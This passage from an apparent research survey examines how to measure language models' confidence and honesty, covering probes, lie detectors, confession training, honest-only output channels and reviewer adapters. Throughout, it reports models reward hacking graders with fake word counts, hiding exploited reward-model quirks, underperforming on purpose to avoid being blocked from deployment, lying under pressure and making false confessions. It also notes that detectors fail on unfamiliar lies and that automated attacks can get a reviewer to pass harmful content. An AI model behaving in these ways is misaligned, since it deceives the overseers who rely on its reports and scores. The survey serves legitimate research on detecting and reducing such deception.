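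In all 15 tested configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, stated probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. They therefore respond to evidence, which is the minimum to expect of a credence. In 13 configurations, the move was 2 to 9 points smaller when "Someone said that" introduced the evidence. Trusting hearsay less is reasonable, so this isn't necessarily a distortion. Moves in the wrong direction were also more common with this wording in the first seven configurations, rising from 9.2 to 11.7 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. Jhang interprets this as more than simple discounting, but some extra reversals are expected whenever the average move shrinks and the noise doesn't.

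The form of the request also affected the answers, which is harder to justify because it has no bearing on whether the statement is true. Asking for five weighted estimates made extreme answers (5 percent or less, or 95 percent or more) rarer in every configuration and weakened the response to evidence in most of them. For OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, the average move fell from 20.0 to 6.3 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol it fell only from 25.3 to 22.8, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 there was no clear change. Repeating a request for a single probability moved the answer by an average of 9.6 points on Qwen3-8B and 2.3 on GPT-6.1 Sol. Jhang's dataset records only which way each sentence should move the estimate, so the results can't show which format gives the better number.

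### No credence, or one that questions distort

These results allow two readings. A model may have no single credence, and each method measures something different, such as fluency, readiness to commit or deference to the user. Or a single credence may underlie the outputs, and most methods of asking distort it. Only the second reading implies that a researcher who has inferred the credence from some of a model's outputs should be able to predict the rest.

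In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested that prediction on 500 cases in each of three fields. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case the researchers collected 16 outputs. Some were probabilities or ratings, and others were decisions, including bets at given odds and choices with given penalties for each kind of mistake.

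They then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stands for the credence in each case. For a yes-or-no decision of type j,

logit P(yes) = aⱼ + bⱼ × logit(z)

Each type of decision can have its own threshold and steepness, set by aⱼ and bⱼ, but depends on the case only through z. The researchers estimated z from the stated probabilities and used it to predict the decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the stated probabilities.

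For highly capable models, the hidden number z predicted the order of held-out outputs correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time and explained 60 to 90 percent of their variation. The fit was much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the fit, which counts against the idea that capable models answer different kinds of question from separate beliefs. Stated probabilities were also fairly good measurements of z, especially in the most capable models.

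Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's decisions carry information that its stated probabilities leave out. If a stated probability captured everything the model believed about a diagnosis, the model's decision would add no information about the patient's true condition. Across four medical tasks the decisions did add information, so the stated probabilities left out somewhat of what the models believed, though the difference was small for the strongest models. Stated probabilities did worse in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), where they differed markedly from the probabilities implied by the model's actual choices. But those were probabilities of the model's own choices, and a model could predict its choices poorly and still report its credence in a factual claim well.

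Kumaran's results fit the single-credence reading better than they first seem to. Stated confidence was correlated with later decisions there too, and token probability was the signal that differed. But stated confidence was an incomplete summary, because token probabilities contained evidence about correctness that it missed, and that evidence also influenced the decisions. *Not One Belief* tested small models, and Smolin and Wilder's method works poorly on weaker models, so those two studies don't contradict each other either.

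For capable models answering neutral factual questions, the evidence favours one credence that most methods measure imperfectly. Small models are often better described as having several signals and no single credence. The evidence for capable models has limits. Some patients are obviously sicker than others, so a single number can rank 500 of them well even if the outputs disagree considerably about an individual patient. None of the 16 requests came from a user who wanted a particular answer, which is when the signals in *Not One Belief* diverged most. Smolin and Wilder also use a looser standard than Keeling and Street. They count a model as having a belief if attributing one predicts its behaviour well, which is evidence for a mental state that causes the behaviour but doesn't establish one.

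A developer who only wants accurate numbers can leave that last question open, but still has to choose a signal and a wording, because the studies show that changing either can change the number. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, split the run into several continuations and measured the credence in each. They found that it changed meaningfully during reasoning. Reports of 0.60 before the model thinks about the bridge and 0.80 afterwards could both be honest, so a credence report needs to state which point in the run it describes.

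## Probes and lie detectors as a view of the model's belief

The wording of a question can change the confidence a model states, so some researchers examine the model's activations instead. If the activations contained a clear record of the model's credence that 1907 was right, a developer could take the credence report from them without relying on the model's stated confidence.

### How a linear probe works

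At each layer of its network, a language model turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For example, if the activations are 0.8 and 0.4, the weights are 1 and −1, and b is zero, then the sum is 0.4 and the probability is 0.60.

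To find the weights, researchers collect activations for statements they know to be true or false, then adjust w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until the probabilities fit the labels. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to memorize its examples. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used 800 true and 800 false statements and took the activations at the last token of each. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a statement's activations lie. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

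If a probe correctly sorts new statements into true and false, the model's activations contain information that correlates with truth, but the model may not use it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) could predict both correctness and the model's stated confidence from activations at some positions in the prompt, even though altering those activations did not change the stated confidence.

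The probe may also have learned something other than truth, such as plausibility. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled their probe's readings so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In a model trained to play historical characters, scientific errors that people once believed, such as the idea that an aether carries light waves, scored 0.43, and the character training accounted for only 0.05 of that. The probe had been trained on simple factual statements, so it may have responded to how reasonable the old errors sound, or just to their unfamiliar subject matter. A probe that tracks plausibility would also have trouble with a wrong opening date, because 1907 and 1911 sound equally plausible.

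Early studies found that probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers took this as a sign that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined disagreements between probes and answers in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On one set of science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1 percent of the time and the probe 88.6 percent. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was unsure, and better calibration explained much of the probe's lead. Only one of the three datasets had many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. The probe had also learned from labelled examples that the model had never seen. Once trained on such examples, GPT-2 XL beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

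### Accuracy and stated confidence in different directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained separate probes for accuracy and stated confidence in versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For accuracy, they had each model attempt every question 50 times, with a prompt that didn't mention confidence, and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers. In the Qwen model they show in detail, the reading along a single direction correlated at 0.80 with accuracy. On new questions, the best probe explained 55 percent of the variation in accuracy. Another probe, trained to predict the confidence the model stated when asked, explained up to 85 percent of the variation in stated confidence.

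The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. A stronger test deleted the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The probe for stated confidence still kept 96 to 99 percent of its explanatory power, so whatever determines the stated number has little to do with the information about accuracy. Miao and Ungar conclude that these models contain the information needed for calibrated reports but don't use it when they state a number.

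They then compared a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating with one that asked for both a rating and a solution. This time they found the confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and found the accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions rose as high as +0.26 with the rating alone and fell as low as −0.63 with the combined prompt, where activations that went with higher stated confidence tended to go with lower accuracy. The two figures come from different layers, so they don't measure the change at any single layer, but with the combined prompt the directions were opposed at every layer.

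Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but written reasoning can't be the cause. The combined prompt requests the number first and then the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The request for a solution must have changed the activations by itself.

This still favours asking for the report in a separate pass, with no other task in the prompt. When Miao and Ungar altered the model's activations to correct its stated confidence while it was also solving the problem, its solutions got worse. A separate pass also prevents this, because the correction can't affect the answer. However, they ran their separate pass before the model had answered, so the confidence it reports, like EliCal's, applies to the question and not to the particular answer "1907".

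Their correction first uses a probe to predict the model's accuracy on the question, and calibrates that prediction on a held-out set of questions. The researchers then steer the model as it states its confidence, by adding a multiple of the stated-confidence direction to its activations. On mathematics problems, steering could move Mistral's average stated confidence from 65 out of 100 down to 23 or up to 99. For each question, the system picks the amount of steering that should produce the probe's number on average. If the probe predicted 0.60 for the bridge and the model would otherwise have said 0.90, the system would lower the stated confidence to about 0.60.

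| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar summarize this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but the figures for individual models range more widely. All the figures come from mathematics problems. Each compares the average of 50 stated numbers with the success rate over 50 attempts, so a single steered statement would be noisier.

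A developer may not need the steering, since it makes the model repeat a number that the probe has already produced. The developer could display that number directly. The study doesn't compare the two approaches. Steering would let the number appear in the model's own words, but a user might then mistake the output of a separate probe for the model's own judgement.

### When a model works out its confidence

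A second pass could prompt the model to judge its answer from scratch or to retrieve a judgement it made while answering. Kumaran and colleagues tested these possibilities, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break and a request for a confidence rating. The model processes text from left to right, so the request can't affect its processing at the line break. If its confidence is already represented there, it must have formed without the request.

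Steering the activations at that line break raised or lowered the rating, while steering at the very next token did nothing. The researchers also copied the line-break activations from a question the model was unsure about into one it was sure about. Its rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. When they stopped the model from drawing directly on the question and answer at the point where it writes its rating, the effect was no larger than that of blocking an irrelevant token. With a shorter prompt, blocking the path from the line break changed the rating in about 21 percent of cases, roughly twice as many.

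So the model seems to evaluate its answer as it finishes writing, store the result just after the answer, and retrieve it when asked. The effects were partial, and Kumaran and colleagues think other routes may contribute. The pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

The stored evaluation contains more information than token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's word probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 percent. This is encouraging for second-pass reports, since the evaluation appears to exist before anyone asks for it. The results don't establish that the evaluation is a credence, and Kumaran's separate finding that stated ratings track readiness to commit suggests that it may be partly something else.

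These results seem to conflict with Miao and Ungar's, because Gemma's ratings did separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71. But the studies differ in when the models gave their ratings, as well as in model size. Gemma rated an answer it could see, while the smaller models rated their chances on a problem they hadn't tried. If a model forms its evaluation while answering, asking beforehand can't retrieve it.

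### Whether the belief is the model's or the persona's

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a language model to an author and the assistant to one of the author's characters. Early training on text teaches the model to imitate many people, fictional characters and machines. Later training refines one persona, which they call the Assistant. They think it reasonable to speak of the Assistant's beliefs, as one would with a character in a novel, but are more cautious about attributing beliefs to the model.

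In one of their examples, a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may be making the same mistake. Similarly, a model might have learned good evidence that the answer is 1911 but predict that the Assistant would say 1907. A credence report in the Assistant's voice would then express high confidence in 1907, while a probe might detect the evidence for 1911.

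Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this picture is. They describe one view in which the model has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask, and another in which it is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. The problem for a credence report arises on both views, because a model without hidden goals can still have information that the character lacks.

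*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* looked for such a gap in one model. The researchers trained it on about 20,000 invented documents describing Qwen3 as mistakenly believing a certain claim. They then told the model it was either Qwen or Claude and asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. A model that only predicts its character would answer as if the claim were true when told it was Qwen, but not when told it was Claude.

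When the mistake was harmless, such as one about the chemistry of an enzyme, the model usually made it more often as Qwen than as Claude. It did this much less when the mistake could hurt the user, as with a false claim about the conditions in which a toxic compound forms. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen held the belief but didn't adopt it. In another test, they taught the model facts from 2025 and told it that Qwen's knowledge ends in October 2024. It declined to answer questions about those facts 5 percent of the time as Qwen and 2 percent as Claude.

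The researchers had expected a larger effect and regard the result as negative. Some of the effect may also arise because "You are Qwen3" acts as an instruction to play a part. So for this model, a report in the persona's voice would mostly draw on the model's knowledge. But training text about what an assistant believes can make such reports differ slightly from that knowledge, and developers who publish a lot about their assistants' weaknesses might accidentally increase the difference.

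Sturgeon and colleagues studied a larger gap, between a model and a character whose beliefs are clearly out of date. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, including Darwin, and tested it on claims that are false today but that the character would have accepted. They used probes to measure whether the claims moved toward "true". They also presented each claim as something the model had said, replied that many experts disagree, and checked whether the model stood by the claim. Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

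For comparison, another copy of the model was trained on harmful medical advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment.

| Training | Shift toward "true" on the probe | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More extensive character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
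| Harmful medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

With the lighter training, the model spoke convincingly as the character without treating the character's errors as true. When it was playing Darwin and was challenged about the aether, it withdrew the claim but stayed in character, saying he was no physicist. The model trained on harmful advice usually kept defending its position when challenged, for instance when it had defended an atrocity.

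The +0.28 shift isn't fully comparable with the other two figures in that row, which cover 13 kinds of claim. It covers only claims that deny atrocities or praise the people who committed them. Those claims shifted the most, while neutral claims hardly shifted. Still, harmful advice also had a larger effect than character training when both used the same amount of data and the same method.

A chat assistant gets its persona from extensive training, so it is probably more like the model in the middle row than like one told to play Darwin for a single conversation. If character training led an assistant to treat a false claim as true, the probe reading could shift along with the assistant's words, and comparing the two would then show no mismatch. The training in the middle row also changed the direction that best separated true from false statements, and the new direction had a cosine similarity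 of only 0.40 with the original. A developer would therefore have to refit the probe after every such round of training.

### Why it is hard to label a lie

A lie detector has an easier task than a credence probe because it only has to flag statements the model believes are false. If detectors miss these, they are unlikely to detect that "definitely" overstates a credence of 0.60. But to test a detector, researchers need examples where they know what the model believed.

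Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that clear examples of deception by AIs are scarce. Some apparent deception is only a reflex. A stick insect fools birds without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned to respond to the name without aiming to mislead her.

Role-play is another source of doubt. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a short story would. The reply was false, but the model may have treated the exchange as fiction.

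Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and then found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" a lie would be assuming that the model still believed it was Gemini.

Even deliberate falsehoods can be hard to classify. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, demanded a single letter and added that a right answer would help make a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so to obstruct them, which makes it odd to call the wrong answer deception.

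Using the model's written reasoning as evidence of its beliefs helps with some of these cases. But a detector tested only on lies that appear in the reasoning might miss lies that don't, and a detector is most needed for those.

### How well lie detectors work

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. They asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, such as a threat or an assigned role, and looked for contradictions. Another model, given full information about each case, reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

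They then trained Gemma models to answer the question "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts. This method fine-tunes the whole model's response instead of adding a probe. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the untrained model. The detectors seemed to learn what each setting looked like. One trained on a model that denied being able to read ASCII art also worked when a model hid its skill at chess, since both lies involve a claim of inability. Training on factual lies didn't help detect lies in role-play.

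Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some models can't detect their own lies because they lack access to what caused their answers. In one setting, the model learned from examples that a star marks the right option. It then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the star. If the part of the computation that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, training the model to answer "Did you lie?" can't supply it. A credence report would also miss errors caused this way.

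Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied. The larger Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no special training. A second pass for credence might also work better if it presented the answer as someone else's, though nobody in this study tested this.

At the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to get more reliable labels by building 13 models with hidden beliefs. Models in one group had learned to believe that the user was a particular sex and to deny knowing it. When asked to translate a sentence into French, a model that believed the user was a woman would use feminine forms and cite the user's sex in its written reasoning. When asked directly, it said that it had no information. The belief also affected tasks unlike those in training, in 60 percent of cases for one base model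 and 78 percent for the other. Not every task required the belief, so the target was not 100 percent.

They compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The first probe in the table reads the activations in the answer itself. The "did you lie?" probe reads them where the model answers yes or no to that question. The third detector uses a pattern in the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

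| Detector | AUROC on the easier lies | AUROC on the harder lies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma (Hopkins and colleagues) | 0.95, kinds of lie in its training | 0.70–0.75, other kinds |
| Probe on the answer (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.91, prompted lies | 0.75, trained lies |
| "Did you lie?" probe (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.87, prompted lies | 0.75, trained lies |
| Unrelated questions (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.93, prompted lies | 0.62, trained lies |

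The results look worse when a detector has to label each answer as a lie or honest. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so 0.5 is chance. It fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the probe on the answer, from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "did you lie?" probe, and from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated questions. The probe on the answer still ranked the trained lies above honest answers fairly often, but the cutoff its developers had set on ordinary text no longer worked for these models.

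A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They describe the underlying problem as circular. Researchers can't prove that a model holds a belief it denies unless they can already detect the lie in some way, so their test can include only detectable lies.

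Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. Even so, 0.85 is too low for routine use on individual answers. Suppose a detector catches 85 percent of lies and passes 85 percent of honest answers, and 100 of 10,000 answers are lies. It would flag 85 lies and 1,485 honest answers, so only about one flagged answer in twenty would be a lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

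### Using a probe as the report or as a check

A probe could provide the credence report if it has learned to predict whether an answer is right. To train it, a developer needs only questions with known answers, and can then measure its calibration on new questions and correct it. For factual questions similar to those in training, the probe could therefore supply a number like the 0.60 beside the bridge date. Miao and Ungar's results suggest that this number could be more accurate than the one a small model states.

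A probe's probability would be an estimate about the model, much as an insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash. It could be judged for accuracy but not for honesty, because the model wouldn't be reporting anything. It would also come without reasons, and on an unfamiliar kind of question it could be badly wrong while looking just as precise. For example, a probe will give a probability for "affirmative action is just", although its training included no labels for such claims.

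To find out whether the model's own report is honest, a developer would need a probe for belief, but nobody has reliable labels to train or test one. A probe is therefore useful here only as a check. If the assistant writes "It definitely opened in 1907" and reports a credence of 0.95, but the probe reads 0.30, the developer has a reason to look the date up or sample more answers, though the probe could be wrong. If the probe also read 0.95, that would be only weak reassurance, since the same training may have shifted both numbers.

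The check could also become less reliable if developers use it in training. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any of their models to evade a detector, so their scores don't show how well a probe would work after developers had rewarded a model for agreeing with it.

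## Training experiments on a channel rewarded only for honesty

Developers can also leave the activations alone and try to make the model's own report more honest by changing how they reward it. One way is an honest-only channel, a marked output that they train only for honesty. OpenAI and Anthropic both experimented with such channels in 2025. Their tests were about misconduct, such as cheating on a task, and barely covered probabilities, so it is unclear how much of what they found applies to credences.

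### How OpenAI trains a confession

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its 2025 reasoning models, to write confessions after its answers. In each confession, the model lists everything the answer should have done, including meeting unstated goals, judges whether the answer did it, and notes any uncertainties or hard judgement calls. The confession has its own reward, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

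In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences without getting the counts right, which could fool a careless grader. In its confession, the model then marked the word-count instruction as failed.

Developers don't know in advance whether an answer broke a rule. If they knew for certain, OpenAI points out, they could just penalize the answer. The grader instead rewards a confession that the evidence supports. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in this method because developers can add confessions to all of a model's ordinary training tasks, so the model doesn't learn to confess only in situations that look like safety tests.

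### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

If a model can fool the grader of its answers, it can presumably fool the grader of its confessions too. Barak and colleagues accept this but argue that fooling the second grader usually isn't worthwhile. In their example, an honest attempt at a hard coding task has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader, so training favours the cheat.

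When the confession is due, the model can deny having cheated, which might again trick the grader half the time. Or it can admit the cheat and show how it worked. If h is the chance that the grader accepts an honest confession and d is the chance that it accepts a false denial, honesty earns more on average when

h > d

With d at 0.5, an honest confession only has to convince the grader more than half the time. That should be easy, because the grader has to check one specific fault instead of searching the whole answer. More blatant cheating is also easier to prove.

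The inequality can fail for subtle faults, as other safety researchers objected. If the grader has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing a subtle manipulation on its own, and a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding an honest confession of it and marking that confession inaccurate, then h is 0.95 and d is 0.999. The model then expects more reward for admitting a trivial slip and leaving out the manipulation. Barak replied that OpenAI was exploring graders with more computing time than the model, and heavy penalties for any manipulation that the confession omits. Both measures work only if the grader finds the manipulation reasonably often.

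Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar inequality, though not on confessions. In one of their tasks, a model judged whether a Python function was correct. It earned b for the verdict "correct", which nobody checked, and r for "buggy" if it supplied an input on which the function really failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, honesty about buggy programs pays better when

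p × r / b > 1

Across seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly every time. On the simpler of the two logic puzzle sets, some runs slightly below it recovered from an early fall in honesty, because the model got better at justifying its honest verdicts before bluffing took over. But the reward for the honest verdict can be too large. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A confession grader that scores admissions too generously could similarly teach a model to confess to things it hadn't done.

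### What OpenAI found

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. This is a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of failures left unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 22 percent if the model misbehaved in 20 percent of its answers, but only 5.5 percent if it misbehaved in 80 percent.

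In the most interesting experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a grader that was bad at counting to score both the answers and the confessions in tasks like the letter. As training went on, the trained model learned to trick this grader, which scored its answers higher while a stronger evaluator scored them lower. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, and eventually the trained model admitted nearly every failure. A grader that can't reliably count words can apparently still confirm a miscount once the confession points it out.

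Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to name the behaviour as the reason it had failed an instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. When the model hadn't misbehaved, training made little difference. But in one test, the model had reason to answer badly on purpose, because a score above 50 percent would stop its developers from deploying it. After training, it was less likely to confess fully in this test. In most of these cases it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say why.

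The method requires developers not to punish the behaviour a model confesses. The Center for AI Safety warns that confessions may stop working if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, since that training also favours models that misbehave without confessing. A credence report has the same weakness. If a company penalized answers whenever the report showed low credence, the model could avoid the penalty by reporting a higher number.

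### Anthropic's honest-only block

In November 2025, Anthropic published tests of honesty training and lie detection on a varied set of dishonest models. Sam Marks, a co-author, suggested that training a model to report on itself might help either by correcting the assistant's tendency to lie or by creating a separate channel that the tendency doesn't affect. Marks thinks the second is possible because reasoning models sometimes write "let's hack" in their private reasoning before they cheat. Hiding the plan there earns them no extra reward, so training does little to teach them to hide it.

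The first approach, training the assistant to be honest on unrelated material, raised its average honesty from 27 to 52 percent across five test settings. In three of them, researchers had explicitly trained the models to lie.

In the second approach, the researchers marked off a block of output with honest_only tags and trained it only on honest content. They tried giving the block a style unlike the assistant's. They also tried training the assistant to lie in reply to the same questions that the model answered honestly in the block, so that the model would learn to treat the two differently. None of this worked better than training the assistant to be more honest and then adding the tags at test time. Inside the block, the model lied about the same information as it did when speaking as the assistant, although nobody had trained it to lie there.

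Some of those models may have believed their lies, in which case a perfectly honest channel would repeat them. Cooney and colleagues found that models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Marks, however, describes the lies in this study as real ones. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* offers a more natural test, using Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give the right one, so they must know it. If an honest-only block consistently gave the right answer while the assistant kept giving the false one, that would be good evidence for a separate channel.

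Marks also argues that honesty training works only on cases where the model would otherwise have lied. The evidence comes from *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which trained models on short exchanges in which the assistant answers a factual question, the user asks whether that answer was truthful, and the assistant replies honestly. In the main experiment, the training also taught the model to give false first answers half the time. According to Marks, who heard this privately from an author, the training had almost no effect on later tests when the researchers didn't also train the model to give false answers. The model was already admitting false answers every time, so there was no dishonesty to correct.

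If Marks is right, a developer can't make credence reports more honest by training on easy questions such as whether mice are smaller than elephants. The training set has to include questions on which the model would otherwise overstate its confidence.

### Whether the training improved honesty or thoroughness

Marks doubted that OpenAI's training had made the model more honest. The untrained model already confessed quite well, and the training tasks gave it no obvious reason to lie in a confession. Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI authors, reported that a check of the untrained model's failed confessions found no deliberate omissions. Marks concluded that the trained model was probably more thorough, or just better at writing confessions.

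The tests used a different judge from the training grader, with a different question. On the test of deliberate underperformance, for example, the judge assessed whether the confession suggested that the model had answered problems incorrectly. After Wu explained this, Marks gave up the suspicion that the model had merely learned what its grader liked. Wu acknowledged that a milder version of the problem could remain, because the training grader seemed to score long confessions higher, and a long confession contains more sentences that the second judge could count as an admission. On some tests, the model became slightly more likely to confess to things it hadn't done.

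Wu's main counterexample was the experiment with the weak grader, in which the model learned to cheat through ordinary training and still came to admit it. Wu also thought trying harder to get the right answer comes close to being more honest. This is often true of a credence report, because a user who sees 0.60 cares whether the number is accurate, not how the model arrived at it. The difference between effort and honesty matters when training has given the model an incentive to sound sure. A more thorough model might then estimate the doubt about 1907 more precisely and still report 0.95.

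Both sides agreed that it would help to repeat the training with the weak grader, but without rewarding confessions, and then ask for confessions. The OpenAI authors expected the confessions not to improve. Marks expected that they wouldn't get worse and might improve, because in some unpublished coding experiments models had become slightly better at recognizing cheating as they learned to cheat. If Marks is right, the reward for honesty explains less of OpenAI's result than it seems to.

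Even that experiment wouldn't show whether the training can get a model to confess what it would otherwise conceal. Testing that requires a model that lies in its confessions before the training. Marks also suggested having the user ask for the confession as an ordinary follow-up question. If the model confessed just as well, the special format would add nothing, and asking "How sure are you really?" might get as good an answer as a dedicated credence channel.

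A small independent replication gives some support to Marks's reading. It trained Qwen3-8B for 100 steps on a similar word-count task, with a program counting the words to score the confessions. The confessions became more honest, while the model kept writing false counts in brackets in most of its answers. However, the model hadn't discovered this trick by itself, so the task prompt told it to write the counts. In a separate test on models without confession training, requiring them to number every word before confessing removed most of their false claims of success, which had come mainly from failing to check their work.

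The replication also tested the trained model with system prompts meant to pressure it. Telling the model that a reviewer liked confident answers, or that failures would count against it, did little to reduce honest confessions, but a direct order to claim full compliance reduced them to about 3 percent. A developer who writes the system prompt could probably override a credence report in the same way unless the company that trained the model prevents it.

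### Putting the reporter in an adapter

Dietz and colleagues took separation further with Split Personality Training, which puts the reporter in an adapter that is off while the main model answers. To create training examples, they gave a model the same task twice, once with a neutral system prompt and once with one that encouraged misbehaviour. An outside model saw both versions and wrote a review of each answer, ending in a pass or a fail. Because the reviews drew on information missing from the answer, the adapter couldn't learn to reproduce them just by judging the answer's text.

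They tested the method on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit a grader's invented quirks and to deny doing so. For example, the grader gave higher scores to answers that mentioned countries' populations in parentheses.

| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
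| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The same, with the adapter off while it reads the answer | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer, so the gap between 46 and 97 percent doesn't come only from inside knowledge. But the adapter's reviews often named the invented quirks, which appeared nowhere in its training data, so it must have drawn on what the main model had learned but did not disclose.

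The last row raises doubts about a common argument for self-reports, that the model can access the state it was in when it answered. With the adapter off during reading, the reporter receives exactly the activations the main model produced, yet this version did worse. A variant trained on the dishonest model's own answers caught 96.6 percent of the biased answers but passed only 78 percent of the clean ones. The best reporter reread the answer with its own altered weights, so it may have been making an informed evaluation of the answer more than reporting the state that produced it.

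These figures come from a single run of each version on one dishonest model, and Dietz and colleagues report the best of two to four prompts. In Anthropic's study, training alternative honest personas had done worse than simpler methods, so the success may not carry over to other kinds of dishonesty. Also, only the reporter's weights are separate, and it still reads the conversation. An automated attacker targeting the reporter directly needed about four attempts on average to make it pass harmful content. An extra sentence in the prompt stopped the attacks on Qwen but not on Gemma.

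In the later *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what a model has learned to do in general, instead of what it did in one answer. They trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known habits, such as downplaying fire risks, and then trained one adapter to make every copy describe its own habit. On 56 models with hidden behaviours, an automated investigator succeeded 59 percent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 percent with the next best tool. Another model, with 52 related behaviours, reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never reported the goal behind them, which was to score well with a grader. A similar adapter might get a model to report that it habitually overstates its confidence, but this study did not test that.

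Training a model to admit things can also produce false admissions, and some models make them without such training. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four traits it had never been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself. It confessed to them on 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions, compared with 0 to 2.5 percent for two Qwen models. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model, trained on the output of a harmless one, that made up a detailed and sinister confession. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33 percent of responses from models that did it, but also in 15.8 percent of responses from comparable models that didn't.

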